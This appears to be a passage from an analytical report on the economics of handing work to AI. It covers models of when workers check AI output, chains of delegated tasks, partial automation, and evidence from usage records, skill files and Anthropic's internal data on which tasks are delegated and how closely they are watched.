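The first bit of checking catches errors at a rate of 2R per unit of effort, so it is worth 2.8 × 2R, or 5.6R, to the worker and costs 1. If R is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even the easiest check is worth less than it costs, and the worker never checks. Above that level, the worker adds effort until the next bit is worth only as much as it costs. The table gives the results for four workers who differ only in reliability.

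| Checking reliability | Effort spent checking | Share of AI errors caught | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 1.17 | −0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 58% | 2.03 | 1.73 |

The employer breaks even at a reliability of about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker does check, but the employer still loses. The last two workers spend almost the same effort, but one catches 40 per cent of the errors and the other catches 58 per cent. An employer that records only how long people spend checking would see almost no difference between them.

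Even the best checker here misses 42 per cent of AI's errors, yet the chance of success still rises to 80 per cent, from 75 for the worker alone. A check doesn't have to be thorough to be worthwhile if AI is right most of the time and the worker can fix the errors that checking finds. But these figures are averages, and in the model every failure is equally bad. If a few errors are catastrophic, a 42 per cent miss rate could be unacceptable even when the average outcome improves.

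The example uses invented numbers to show how the mechanism works. Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician's results from a set of X-ray diagnoses. A case counted as a success only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. Of 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded in 17 (44.7 per cent), AI alone in 14 (36.8 per cent), and the clinician with AI in 15 (39.5 per cent). Fitting the model to these results gives an estimate that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of AI's errors, despite spending most of the assisted time on checking. That estimate depends on the one-case difference between AI alone and the clinician with AI. The paper presents the exercise as an illustration, and it should not be treated as stronger evidence.

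### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In the model, a worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated. If delegating one claim is even slightly better than doing it, delegating every similar claim is better still, so the worker delegates either all of the work or none of it.

A worker who checks poorly, with a reliability of 0.1, loses 1.4 in success by delegating without checking, but saves the effort of doing the task. If that effort is 1.39, the worker does every task by hand. If it is 1.41, the worker delegates every task without checking, and the employer loses about 2.18 points per task. A slightly longer form or a busier week could be enough to cause this switch, so a manager watching for a gradual decline in care would have no warning.

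Better AI can trigger the same switch. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the poor checker 1.0, so the worker does it by hand when AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. If AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, the expected loss from delegating falls to 0.05 × 14, or 0.7, so the worker delegates everything unchecked. AI is still less accurate than the worker, and the employer is 1.0 worse off.

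Better checking can have this effect too. A worker with the same cost of 1.0 and the original AI starts to delegate and check the results once the checks' reliability reaches about 0.35. At that point the employer loses about 0.2 points per task compared with manual work. A modest training course could therefore make results slightly worse by giving people just enough confidence to delegate.

The sharp switch depends on the assumption that each delegated task is worth the same. In an extension, Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, to represent the difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job. With the value they use, the poor checker would start delegating when their own cost reaches 1.4, delegate half the work at 1.5 and all of it at 1.6. The basic model also leaves out that real workers learn, copy their colleagues and vary in how they feel about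 a task. A department of different people would probably shift gradually even if each person switched suddenly.

An employer who can see checking effort can encourage it by paying for it. At 0.2 points per unit of effort, the reliability needed before the worker in the main example starts to check falls from 0.18 to 0.14. But the payment rewards effort, which the table showed is a poor indicator of the errors someone catches.

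The model also suggests why tasks that nobody watched might be handed to AI first. A poor checker delegates when the effort saved exceeds the worker's stake in the outcome multiplied by the fall in accuracy. If errors in a task rarely come back to the person who made them, the stake is small. If the stake falls from 14 points to 4, the poor checker delegates any task that takes more than 0.4 points of effort, instead of 1.4. Fewer people would find checking worthwhile, too. At the larger stake, a worker for whom the task takes 1.0 point of effort does it by hand if reliability is below about 0.35, and delegates and checks if it is higher. At the smaller stake, the same worker always delegates, and checks only if reliability is above about 0.71. Huang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it concerns tasks that workers themselves choose to delegate; an employer choosing for them might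 do the opposite.

### Chains of tasks

The output of one task is often the input to the next, and this can lead people to give AI a task even when a person would do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, the worker checks only the last one.

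Checking a step once takes time t, and AI gets the step right with probability q. If the result is wrong, the worker has AI try again, so a single step takes t / q on average. For a chain, the expected time is

t_last / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n),

where t_last is the time needed to prompt AI and check the final output. Lengthening the chain makes failure more likely, but it adds no further checks per attempt.

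The paper works through a three-step example. The insurance labels here are added for illustration.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt, if checked | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and organise the file | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Check coverage | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Draft the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker should do the first two, because AI would need 26.3 units of time for the first and 11.7 for the second, including repeated checks. AI should do only the letter, which takes 4.4 units, and the total for all three steps is 35.4. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. In the plan that takes the least time, AI therefore does the coverage check, which it gets wrong 70 per cent of the time.

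The reason is the first step, which is expensive to do by hand and which AI does reliably. Checking its result separately would take as long as doing it, but including the step in a chain avoids that check. The chain has to pass through the coverage step to reach the letter, so AI is given that step too. Without the first step, the worker would keep coverage, because chaining it to the letter alone would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing coverage by hand and delegating the letter. A capability score for the coverage check would have missed the effect of the step before it and predicted a late handover.

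The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the plan with the lowest total uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both under a single check, and the total falls to 24.2. Small improvements in AI may change nothing until it becomes worthwhile to hand over a chain of steps, and then several steps can move to AI at once.

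All of this assumes that the final check catches every failure in the chain. Demirer and colleagues have AI retry until the whole chain succeeds, which makes sense only if the worker can tell whether it has. A refusal letter can be clear, polite and correctly addressed but rest on a misread exclusion. Suppose the worker always notices a badly written letter and catches 90 per cent of the cases in which an earlier step went wrong. About one in five accepted letters would still rest on an earlier error, because the chain produces so many faulty attempts and the worker could miss the error in any of them. The average time would fall from 15.6 to 12.5 because the worker would stop sooner, so the poor check would make the chain look more efficient.

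The problem shrinks with the more reliable AI that most employers would demand. If AI got the coverage check right 95 per cent of the time, the same worker would accept a letter with a hidden error about once in 90 cases. The danger is greatest when AI is weak at a step between two it does well, and the final output shows little trace of that step.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in practice by combining O*NET tasks with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. O*NET doesn't list tasks in working order, so they had a language model arrange them. Runs of neighbouring AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than a random order would produce. After controls for the type of occupation or the type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. Whether a task two places away involved AI made no clear difference. The researchers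 also examined business processes that practitioners had documented in order. Runs there averaged 1.16 steps, again longer than chance, and processes whose AI-suited steps were scattered used less AI than their exposure would suggest. Across O*NET occupations, the link between scattered steps and lower AI use was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The evidence fits the idea that neighbouring tasks are handed to AI together, but it can't show that handing over one led to handing over the other. The records also don't show whether anyone read the output of one task before AI began the next, so each task could have been checked carefully. The usage data come from a 2025 release, and AI agents can now complete much longer pieces of work, so chains of AI tasks may well be longer now.

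Someone ranking the tasks of a real role would benefit from listing them in the order they are done. A task with a low capability score that falls between two high-scoring tasks deserves a second look, because AI may take it over early, without anyone checking that task separately.

### The case for stopping partway

When tasks form a chain, employers have reason to hand over more of them than a task-by-task comparison would suggest, but the cost of accuracy gives them reason to hand over less. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that employers will often automate only part of a task because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. They study computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, where researchers have good data on what accuracy costs.

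In the experiments, a small system for sorting images into two classes could save 80 per cent of the human effort. A larger one, with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size, saved 91 per cent. For a task with 500 classes, the same expansion raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent. On simple tasks, further accuracy quickly stops being worth its cost. Systems for complicated tasks save less at first and need more investment to become useful at all.

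The firm's total cost is

labour bill × (1 − δr) + cost of AI,

where δ is the share of the work that AI could take over in principle and r is the proportion of that share it actually saves. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 a year on assessing damage, and 40 per cent of the work consists of looking at photographs. A system that saves 80 per cent of the looking costs $15,000 a year, and one that saves all of it costs $50,000. Doing everything by hand costs $100,000, partial automation $83,000 and full automation of the looking $110,000. The insurer should stop partway.

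If ten insurers share each system and divide its cost equally, partial automation falls to $69,500 per insurer and full automation to $65,000, so the better system becomes the cheaper choice. The same reversal appears in the paper's estimates, which cover 420 vision tasks in 263 US occupations. When every firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8 per cent of the pay for vision tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full. When the whole economy shares one system per task, the total rises to 99.6 per cent, with 95.8 points from full automation.

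Li and colleagues nonetheless say that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Their figures support this for firms that build systems alone, but much less for systems that many firms share. Language models resemble the shared case, since a few developers spread the cost of building them over very many users. An insurer may still need to adapt a model to its own policies and records, which would restore some of the case for partial automation.

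The study sets a required accuracy for each task and assumes that once AI reaches it, that part of the work needs no human labour. This leaves out the cost of confirming that the system still meets the standard. Insurers that share a system can split the cost of building it, but each has to check its own outputs, and that cost doesn't fall as more firms join. Including the cost of checking would make full automation less attractive, but only where employers insist on checking.

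Partial automation also doesn't mean that a person is overseeing AI. In the paper's radiology example, AI might narrow a long list of possible findings to a few, and the radiologist would choose among them. The radiologist still has real work to do, but even careful work won't recover the right answer if AI has already dropped it from the list.

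## Comparing the forecast with recorded use

The forecasts described so far rest on judgements about what AI could do, how easily it could learn, and what employers would pay to use and check it. Records of actual use now make it possible to test those forecasts. They support the forecast that people hand desk work to AI before physical work, but not the older expectation that routine work goes first. The records are less useful for judging oversight, because few of them show what people did with AI's output.

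### Four layers of evidence

Lee and colleagues sort measures of exposure into four layers, each closer than the last to handing a task over to AI. Capability is what AI could do. Availability is what people can get in a usable tool. Chopra and colleagues, for example, matched more than 13,000 finished AI tools to the skills that occupations need. Observed exposure is what people use AI for, usually taken from records of conversations. Lee and colleagues add delegated exposure, which is what people have built into a standing AI workflow.

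If the task is writing a letter that refuses an insurance claim, a rating that AI could write it is evidence of capability, and a letter-writing product for insurers is evidence of availability. A clerk who pastes the facts into a chatbot adds to observed exposure, even if the clerk was only curious and threw the draft away. A file of instructions for an agent to draft a refusal whenever an examiner rejects a claim is evidence of delegation, because somebody decided in advance that AI should do this task every time.

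| Layer | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which tasks AI could do or learn | Whether anyone has made a usable tool |
| Availability | Which tasks have tools on sale | Whether workers use the tools |
| Observed | Which tasks people bring to AI | Whether they rely on the result |
| Delegated | Which tasks people have set AI up to do repeatedly | How often the workflow runs, and whether anyone checks it |

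Forecast exposure is much higher than recorded use. The median occupation scores 0.52 on the version of the Eloundou score that gives full weight to tasks needing extra software. On a measure of actual Claude use, the median rounds to 0.00 and the highest score is 0.75. Anthropic, which built the usage measure for its work on labour market impacts, gives a task full weight if people automate it and half weight if they work on it together with Claude. The gap is partly a real lag between what AI can do and what people do with it, but it also arises because the measure covers only Claude, so a task that people do with a rival's chatbot counts as zero.

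Lee and colleagues describe the layers as roughly nested, each inside the one before. The datasets nest less neatly because they cover different people. The boundaries between layers are also debatable, since Lee and colleagues classify the Eloundou score as a measure of availability, although its raters judged what a language model could do with software that might not exist yet. A disagreement between two layers may therefore reflect who supplied the data as much as how far AI has spread.

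### Automated use in chat and in business software

The longest public record of use is Anthropic's Economic Index, which samples conversations with Claude and matches them to O*NET tasks. Claude itself sorts each conversation into one of five kinds. Two count as automation. In directive use, the person hands over a task with little further exchange, and in feedback loops, the person mainly sends the work back for changes. The other three count as augmentation and cover improving a piece of work together, getting feedback on one's own work, and learning.

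The table gives the shares for chat and for the programming interface (API), through which businesses build Claude into their own software. The remaining conversations fit neither group.

| Sample | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| Chat, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Chat, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| API, August 2025 | 77% | 12% |

The chat figures come from *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), which concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation but that the August figure had exaggerated its speed. New features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. The following edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found that augmentation in chat had edged up again by February 2026. Automation through the API had fallen sharply,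 perhaps partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having an agent write and run software, had come to supply much of the API traffic.

The API figure doesn't mean that 77 per cent of the work went unchecked. Anthropic explained in its September 2025 edition that each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. If an insurer's software asks Claude to summarise a file and then shows the summary to an examiner, the record contains only the request and the summary. The record looks fully automated whether the examiner reads the summary closely or not at all. The sample also came from customers who accounted for only about half of API use.

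### The same task in two tools

The June 2026 edition gives no overall automated share, but it includes Anthropic's ratings of how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), grouped by what the conversation produced. Calculations, translations and answers to short questions rank lowest, since the request largely determines the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations rank highest, because Claude has to choose among many acceptable versions.

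The autonomy scale does not measure how hard an output is to check. Claude has little freedom when it translates a letter for a policyholder, but a clerk who can't read Vietnamese can't tell whether the translation is right. The same clerk can see immediately that a web page fails to load, even though Claude has a great deal of freedom when it builds a website. Judging risk by autonomy would therefore mean worrying about the website and overlooking the letter.

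Anthropic also compared Claude Code with its chat products. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to Claude's judgement in Claude Code. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more when producing the same kind of output, and the rest reflected a different mix of outputs. The difference is clearest for blog posts. People make similar requests in both places, but the median chat that produces a post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains one human prompt.

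More capable models don't explain the whole difference. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's Opus models much more often, but among sessions that used the smaller Sonnet, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The users may also differ. Someone who writes blog posts in a programmer's tool has probably had more practice at writing a complete request, and may have a template ready.

This is a problem for every ranking that scores tasks without considering the tool. A blog post gets the same exposure score whether a person steers it through a dozen drafts in one tool or sees nothing until the end in another. The number of rounds measures only monitoring during the work, since a person who sends one prompt may still read the finished post carefully. Anyone ranking the tasks in a role should record which tool people use for each one, because changing software can remove a dozen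 chances to notice an error without anyone deciding to check less.

Experience with AI does not steadily increase delegation either. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked more iteratively and gave fewer one-off orders than newer users. Their conversations also succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after controls for task, model, country and type of use. However, Claude judged whether a conversation succeeded, and people who got poor results may have left before reaching six months. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the most experienced staff will delegate the most.

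The June edition compared conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations with those of the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn, but people took 1.53 times as many turns, so they do not withdraw most from the most valuable work.

The Economic Index has biases that matter for any forecast based on it. It covers one company's customers, and about 42 per cent of chats in February 2026 were personal. It also counts conversations rather than handovers. If people use AI to fix software errors many times a day and to draft refusal letters once a week, the first task dominates the record even if employers handed over both in the same month. The date a task first appears would be better evidence of the order of handover, but few new tasks now appear. By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks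 in 49 per cent of jobs, and that figure had barely changed by February 2026.

The survey Anthropic added in 2026 has a different skew. Roughly 30 per cent of its approximately 9,700 respondents worked in computing, which employs 4 per cent of US workers. Only 12 per cent were women. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than the usage records suggest, as one would expect from frequent users.

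### Tasks that people have built into agents

To measure delegation more directly, Lee and colleagues used skill files. A skill file tells an AI agent how to do one kind of work. It contains a short description of the task and when to do it, followed by full instructions. They started with 3.8 million files that people had published by July 2026 on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They dropped files they couldn't retrieve, files with no instructions or a very short description, files with descriptions in other languages, files unrelated to work, and duplicates. That left 887,568 files.

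A language model then converted each description, and each of 17,951 O*NET task statements, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. The Agentic Adoption Index for an occupation is

AAI = Σ w_t × s_t,

where s_t is the average similarity between task t and all the skill files, and w_t is the weight of that task, based on its O*NET importance rating. The weights for each occupation add up to 1.

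Computer programmers score highest at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons score lowest at 0.041, with roofers and tyre builders not far above. The scores mean little on their own, and Lee and colleagues intend the index only for comparing occupations. The results are fairly stable. Scores from another language model correlated at 0.91 with the originals, and an analysis of about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace produced similar findings.

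The averaging step limits what the index can detect. If 500 people published skills for refusing insurance claims, and each skill had a similarity of 0.8 with the matching O*NET task instead of 0.1, they would raise that task's average across 887,568 files by only about 0.0004, even though they covered the task thoroughly. A high score means that a task is worded like the bulk of skill files, many of which probably concern software. That may be why industrial production managers rank seventh, since O*NET describes much of their work in terms of planning and coordination. Counting the skill files that closely match each task would be a better way to study a single role.

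The index correlates at 0.56 with the reinforcement learning index of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, at 0.47 with the Eloundou score and at 0.26 with the measure of Claude use. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the work of setting up an agent, which people take on only where AI is dependable, whereas anyone can try a chatbot on anything. If they are right, learnability predicts delegation better than chat records do.

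That conclusion needs some caution. At least half of all occupations score close to zero for Claude use, so their ranks on that measure carry little information, which alone would weaken its correlation with the agent index. Physical jobs also score low on both the agent index and the reinforcement learning index, which raises the correlation between those two, as it did between earlier measures. Once Lee and colleagues included pay and education in their models, the gap between the three measures narrowed, and they accounted for 58, 55 and 50 per cent of the variation in the agent index.

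### Why adoption falls among the best-paid professionals

The agent index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree and falls with pay among those that usually require a master's degree or more. Holding the Eloundou score constant, doubling an occupation's pay goes with a rise of about 0.025 in the first group and a fall of about 0.013 in the second. These differences are sizeable, since the middle half of all occupations score between 0.09 and 0.12 on the index.

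Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Expert work may depend on tacit knowledge and personal contact that can't be written down as instructions. Or professionals may be able to write the instructions but choose not to, because they have enough independence to control how quickly others codify their work. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers suggest checking whether the gap closes as agents improve. If it does, the work was hard to specify. If it persists, it becomes more likely that professionals are choosing not to write the instructions.

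Part of the pattern may simply reflect manual work. Five of the 20 lowest scores belong to oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists, who are all highly educated and mostly well paid, but who also work with their hands. The Eloundou score should account for some of this manual work, but it has only three possible labels for each task. A comparison limited to professionals who work at desks, such as lawyers and actuaries, would be more convincing.

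GitHub also gives a selective view, because its contributors are mostly technical early adopters and private workflows, such as an insurer's process for settling claims, never appear there. A published skill shows that somebody thought a task worth specifying, but the author may have written it as a demonstration and never run it. The index therefore measures preparation for delegation, though this is still closer to delegation than what a chat log records.

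### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than most employers have, so their use may show what later stages look like. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff, and its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, most commonly to fix errors in code and understand existing code. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90 per cent, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

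AI began directing the work later. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be generous or inconsistent about what counts as leading. Even if the true figure is half as large, a manager who predicted in February that humans would continue to direct research would have had to revise that forecast within six months.

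People also handed non-technical work to AI. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 the team gave that writing to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude, which are new tasks of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo described.

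Delegated work has grown very fast. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every human hour. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimate of how long a person would need just to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week and, at the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, amounts to more than six million words.

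Engineers can run tests instead of reading every word an agent produces. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, the study also found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed agents' code and people's code. That is encouraging, but engineers reverse only the errors they notice. If they examine agents' code less closely than their colleagues' code, agents' code could contain more errors and still be reversed equally often.

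Anthropic is an unusual employer because it sells the product, and one employee described pressure to "use Claude for everything". Its main work is also software, which is already digital and can often be tested in seconds. An insurer will probably change more slowly. Even so, some of the same changes have reached other firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, but their account suggests that a ranking based on today's job may no longer apply once the job is reorganised.

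### Where judgement still lags

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models judge research, which is a different test from writing code. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

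With 92 pairs, 60 per cent means about 55 matches, compared with an expected 46 from guessing. Guessing would produce at least 55 matches about once in 25 attempts, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky result more likely. The estimate for people is not close to 100 per cent either, which suggests that the labels involve real disagreement. Newer models have done no better. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that two scored near chance and one below it.

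In real research sessions, a Claude model picked a better next step than the researcher in 64 per cent of cases by April 2026, up from 51 per cent for an earlier model in November 2025. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* makes clear that in these sessions the researcher then took a wrong turn, which made the researcher easier to beat. The rise between models is informative, but the 64 per cent does not estimate how often Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

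Both results can be right. Choosing the next step in a session is a local decision, and the later work shows whether it was a good one, whereas comparing two research proposals means predicting the value of work nobody has done yet. The forecasts based on learnability would suggest that learning from clear measures of success should improve judgement about next steps sooner than judgement about proposals.

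### Which predicted orders hold

The prediction that routine work goes first matches recorded use poorly. In November 2025, the most common task in both chat and the API was modifying software to correct errors, at 6 per cent of chats and about a tenth of API records. Finding an error in unfamiliar code is diagnosis, which Autor, Levy and Murnane would not have called routine. Computing tasks as a whole made up about a third of chats and nearly half of API traffic, while office and administrative tasks, where routine work has traditionally been concentrated, made up 13 per cent of API traffic.

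Lee and colleagues tested the prediction using Frey and Osborne's widely cited estimates, made before language models, of which occupations computers would take over. They compared the occupations rated high-risk in those estimates with the half of occupations that score highest on the agent index. The overlap was 0.33, measured as the number of occupations in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

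That overlap is weak. If each group contained 50 of 100 occupations and the two were unrelated, 25 would fall in both by chance and 75 in at least one, giving an overlap of 25 / 75, or 0.33. So if about half of occupations counted as high-risk, the old estimates were almost no help in predicting where people now build agents. They were not the reverse of current use, though, and technical writers and statistical assistants scored high on both measures. The old high-risk group also included many manual jobs that software agents can't do, such as tyre building, which lowers the overlap.

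Within a job, AI may take the harder work and leave the routine work. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic calculated what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already do with Claude. Travel agents would lose complicated trip planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. A forecast that AI takes routine tasks first would have been right about property managers but wrong about travel agents.

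The prediction is more accurate for businesses' automated systems. Office and administrative work rose by 3 percentage points as a share of API traffic between August and November 2025, which Anthropic attributes to tasks such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling. By February 2026, automated sales outreach and monitoring trading positions had each at least doubled their share. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese news account of the October study, links the early effect on junior posts at AI companies to work with clear rules. A clear specification may matter more than routine. The older definition required the steps of a task to be explicit, but an engineer can specify exactly what a program must do without knowing the steps for writing it.

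Cost is also a poor predictor of which tasks are handed to AI first. In the September 2025 data, Anthropic found that API customers used Claude more for tasks that cost more to run. Computing tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks but were far more common. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 10 per cent lower price went with only about 3 per cent more use. These figures cover the price of running Claude but not the cost of building a system around it or checking the results, so they test only part of the cost in the economic models.

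Access to information seems to matter more. Customers who wanted longer outputs had to supply much longer inputs. Across tasks, a 1 per cent increase in input length went with only a 0.38 per cent increase in output length. A program's code is usually in one place, where AI can read it, but the history of a difficult customer may be spread over emails, a database and the memory of whoever last spoke to them. This fits the observability dimension of the reinforcement learning index, and it suggests that a claims office with complete digital files will delegate coverage checks earlier than one where adjusters keep important details in their heads.

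These datasets are a very weak test of the forecast that physical work comes late, although all of them fit it. Chat logs and skill files record what software does, so they would not show even a warehouse full of robots.

The forecast that people would delegate execution to AI before evaluation holds up reasonably well at Anthropic, where Claude wrote most of the code before it led much of the research. But the two were never fully separate, since fixing a program requires judging what is wrong with it. Staff there already have agents review other agents' output, as Hochstein notes, even though models do little better than guessing when they compare research proposals. People have a reason to delegate evaluation before AI is good at it, because there is so much output to review.

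## Are the tasks delegated first the ones people watch least?

Chat logs and skill files record which tasks people give to AI, but not how closely anyone watched those tasks beforehand. To find out whether the least-watched tasks go first, researchers need to compare the order of delegation with a separate measure of scrutiny, and good measures are scarce. The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Tasks with little past scrutiny probably go early in many offices, but employers could easily check most of them. The exceptions are more worrying. They include file summaries, which few people watched before and which take a long time to check now.

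### Measures of scrutiny before AI

The most direct US measure of how often work is checked comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*, whose field economists interview supervisors, personnel managers and owners about what each job requires. In the survey handbook's examples, fast food workers may have their work reviewed more than once a day, and software developers less than once a day. So more difficult or valuable work isn't necessarily checked more often.

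The current form from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has five answers for how often work is checked: every few minutes, at least hourly, at least daily, at least weekly, and less than weekly, "including never". The last category combines work that an auditor samples every month with work that nobody has ever looked at, which makes the least-watched tasks harder to find. The form also allows only one answer per job, and the published estimates reflect the maximum frequency. If a supervisor looks at one of a clerk's tasks every hour and never looks at the other five, the clerk may count as checked hourly.

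Supervision ratios are a cruder substitute. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers* profile for 2024, 17.3 per cent of workers supervised others, or about one supervisor for every five other workers. The bureau's figure for computer and mathematical workers in 2025 was 10 per cent, or one for every nine. But many people who supervise programmers are classified as managers, a separate occupational group, so programmers look less supervised than they are.

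The survey also records whether a supervisor is nearby. A supervisor was present for 56.3 per cent of all workers in 2024, and in the immediate work area for 41.4 per cent of computer and mathematical workers in 2025. Proximity is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since a supervisor can review every line from another city or ignore the work from the next desk. The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against comparing estimates from different releases. The Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) explains that the estimates are not a time series, so they also can't show whether scrutiny is rising or falling.

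O*NET's ratings of working conditions are closer to a measure of stakes. In one of them, workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake "that was not easily correctable". The average across 894 occupations is 3.03 out of 5, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, an online copy of the data. The question excludes easily corrected mistakes, so the answers don't show how many mistakes people catch in time. Some jobs with high ratings may be closely watched because of the stakes, while in others errors may be serious because nobody catches them.

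Several other O*NET ratings measure how much workers watch things or other people, rather than how much they are watched themselves. These include inspecting equipment, monitoring processes, and responsibility for other people's results, which averages 3.30 in Singulariki's *Work Outcomes and Results of Other Workers*. An examiner who audits claims all day would score high on monitoring even if nobody ever audited the examiner. Each level scale also has its own reference points, as O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* warns, so a level of 50 for inspecting can't be compared with a level of 50 for monitoring. On the speaking scale, for example, 28 means greeting tourists and 85 means arguing a case before the Supreme Court.

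O*NET also has a rating for freedom to make decisions, which may be a better sign of light supervision. But an adjuster can be free to settle a claim and still have an examiner review the settlement a month later.

An employer's own review rules are the most specific measure of oversight because they apply to single tasks, and the employer already has them in writing. They set the payment above which an adjuster needs approval, the letters that need a second signature and the share of closed files that an examiner samples. But they record only what should happen. A supervisor who signs 40 letters in ten minutes has followed the rule, and the rules omit informal checks, such as a colleague's habit of glancing at the figures before a letter goes out.

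### Thirty-five features of a task and how much people use Claude for it

Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, came close to making the comparison needed to answer this question. They used Anthropic's data on about four million Claude conversations, matched to O*NET tasks, and had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro score each task from 1 to 10 on 35 features. They then ranked 3,514 tasks by share of conversations and, separately, by each feature, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

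Three of the 35 features bear on oversight: the need for supervision, the consequence of errors and the significance of decisions. If people gave AI the tasks that others watch least, use should fall as the need for supervision rises, and if they gave it low-stakes tasks, use should fall as the other two rise. None of the three is among the five features that Agarwal and colleagues single out as most strongly related to use. The correlations for all the features run from −0.135, for predictable outcomes, to 0.173, for generating ideas, so those for these three fall within that range. A feature at the positive end would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ranking by use, and one at the negative end for less than 2 per cent. With so many tasks, a correlation of only about 0.03 would be statistically significant, so significance alone would not make any of these relationships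 important.

The correlations are small, but they suggest a pattern. Processing information (0.157) and originality (0.151) rank just below idea generation, while frequent repetition (−0.131) is almost as negative as predictability. Use is therefore slightly heavier for open-ended work and slightly lighter for repetitive work. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups, and the table shows how tasks and use are spread among them.

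| Group | Number of tasks | Share of tasks | Approximate share of use | Routine score | Decision-making score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic problem solving | 2,100 | 60% | 70% | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Procedural and analytical | 1,017 | 29% | 25% | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Standardised operational | 397 | 11% | 5% | 7.1 | 4.1 |

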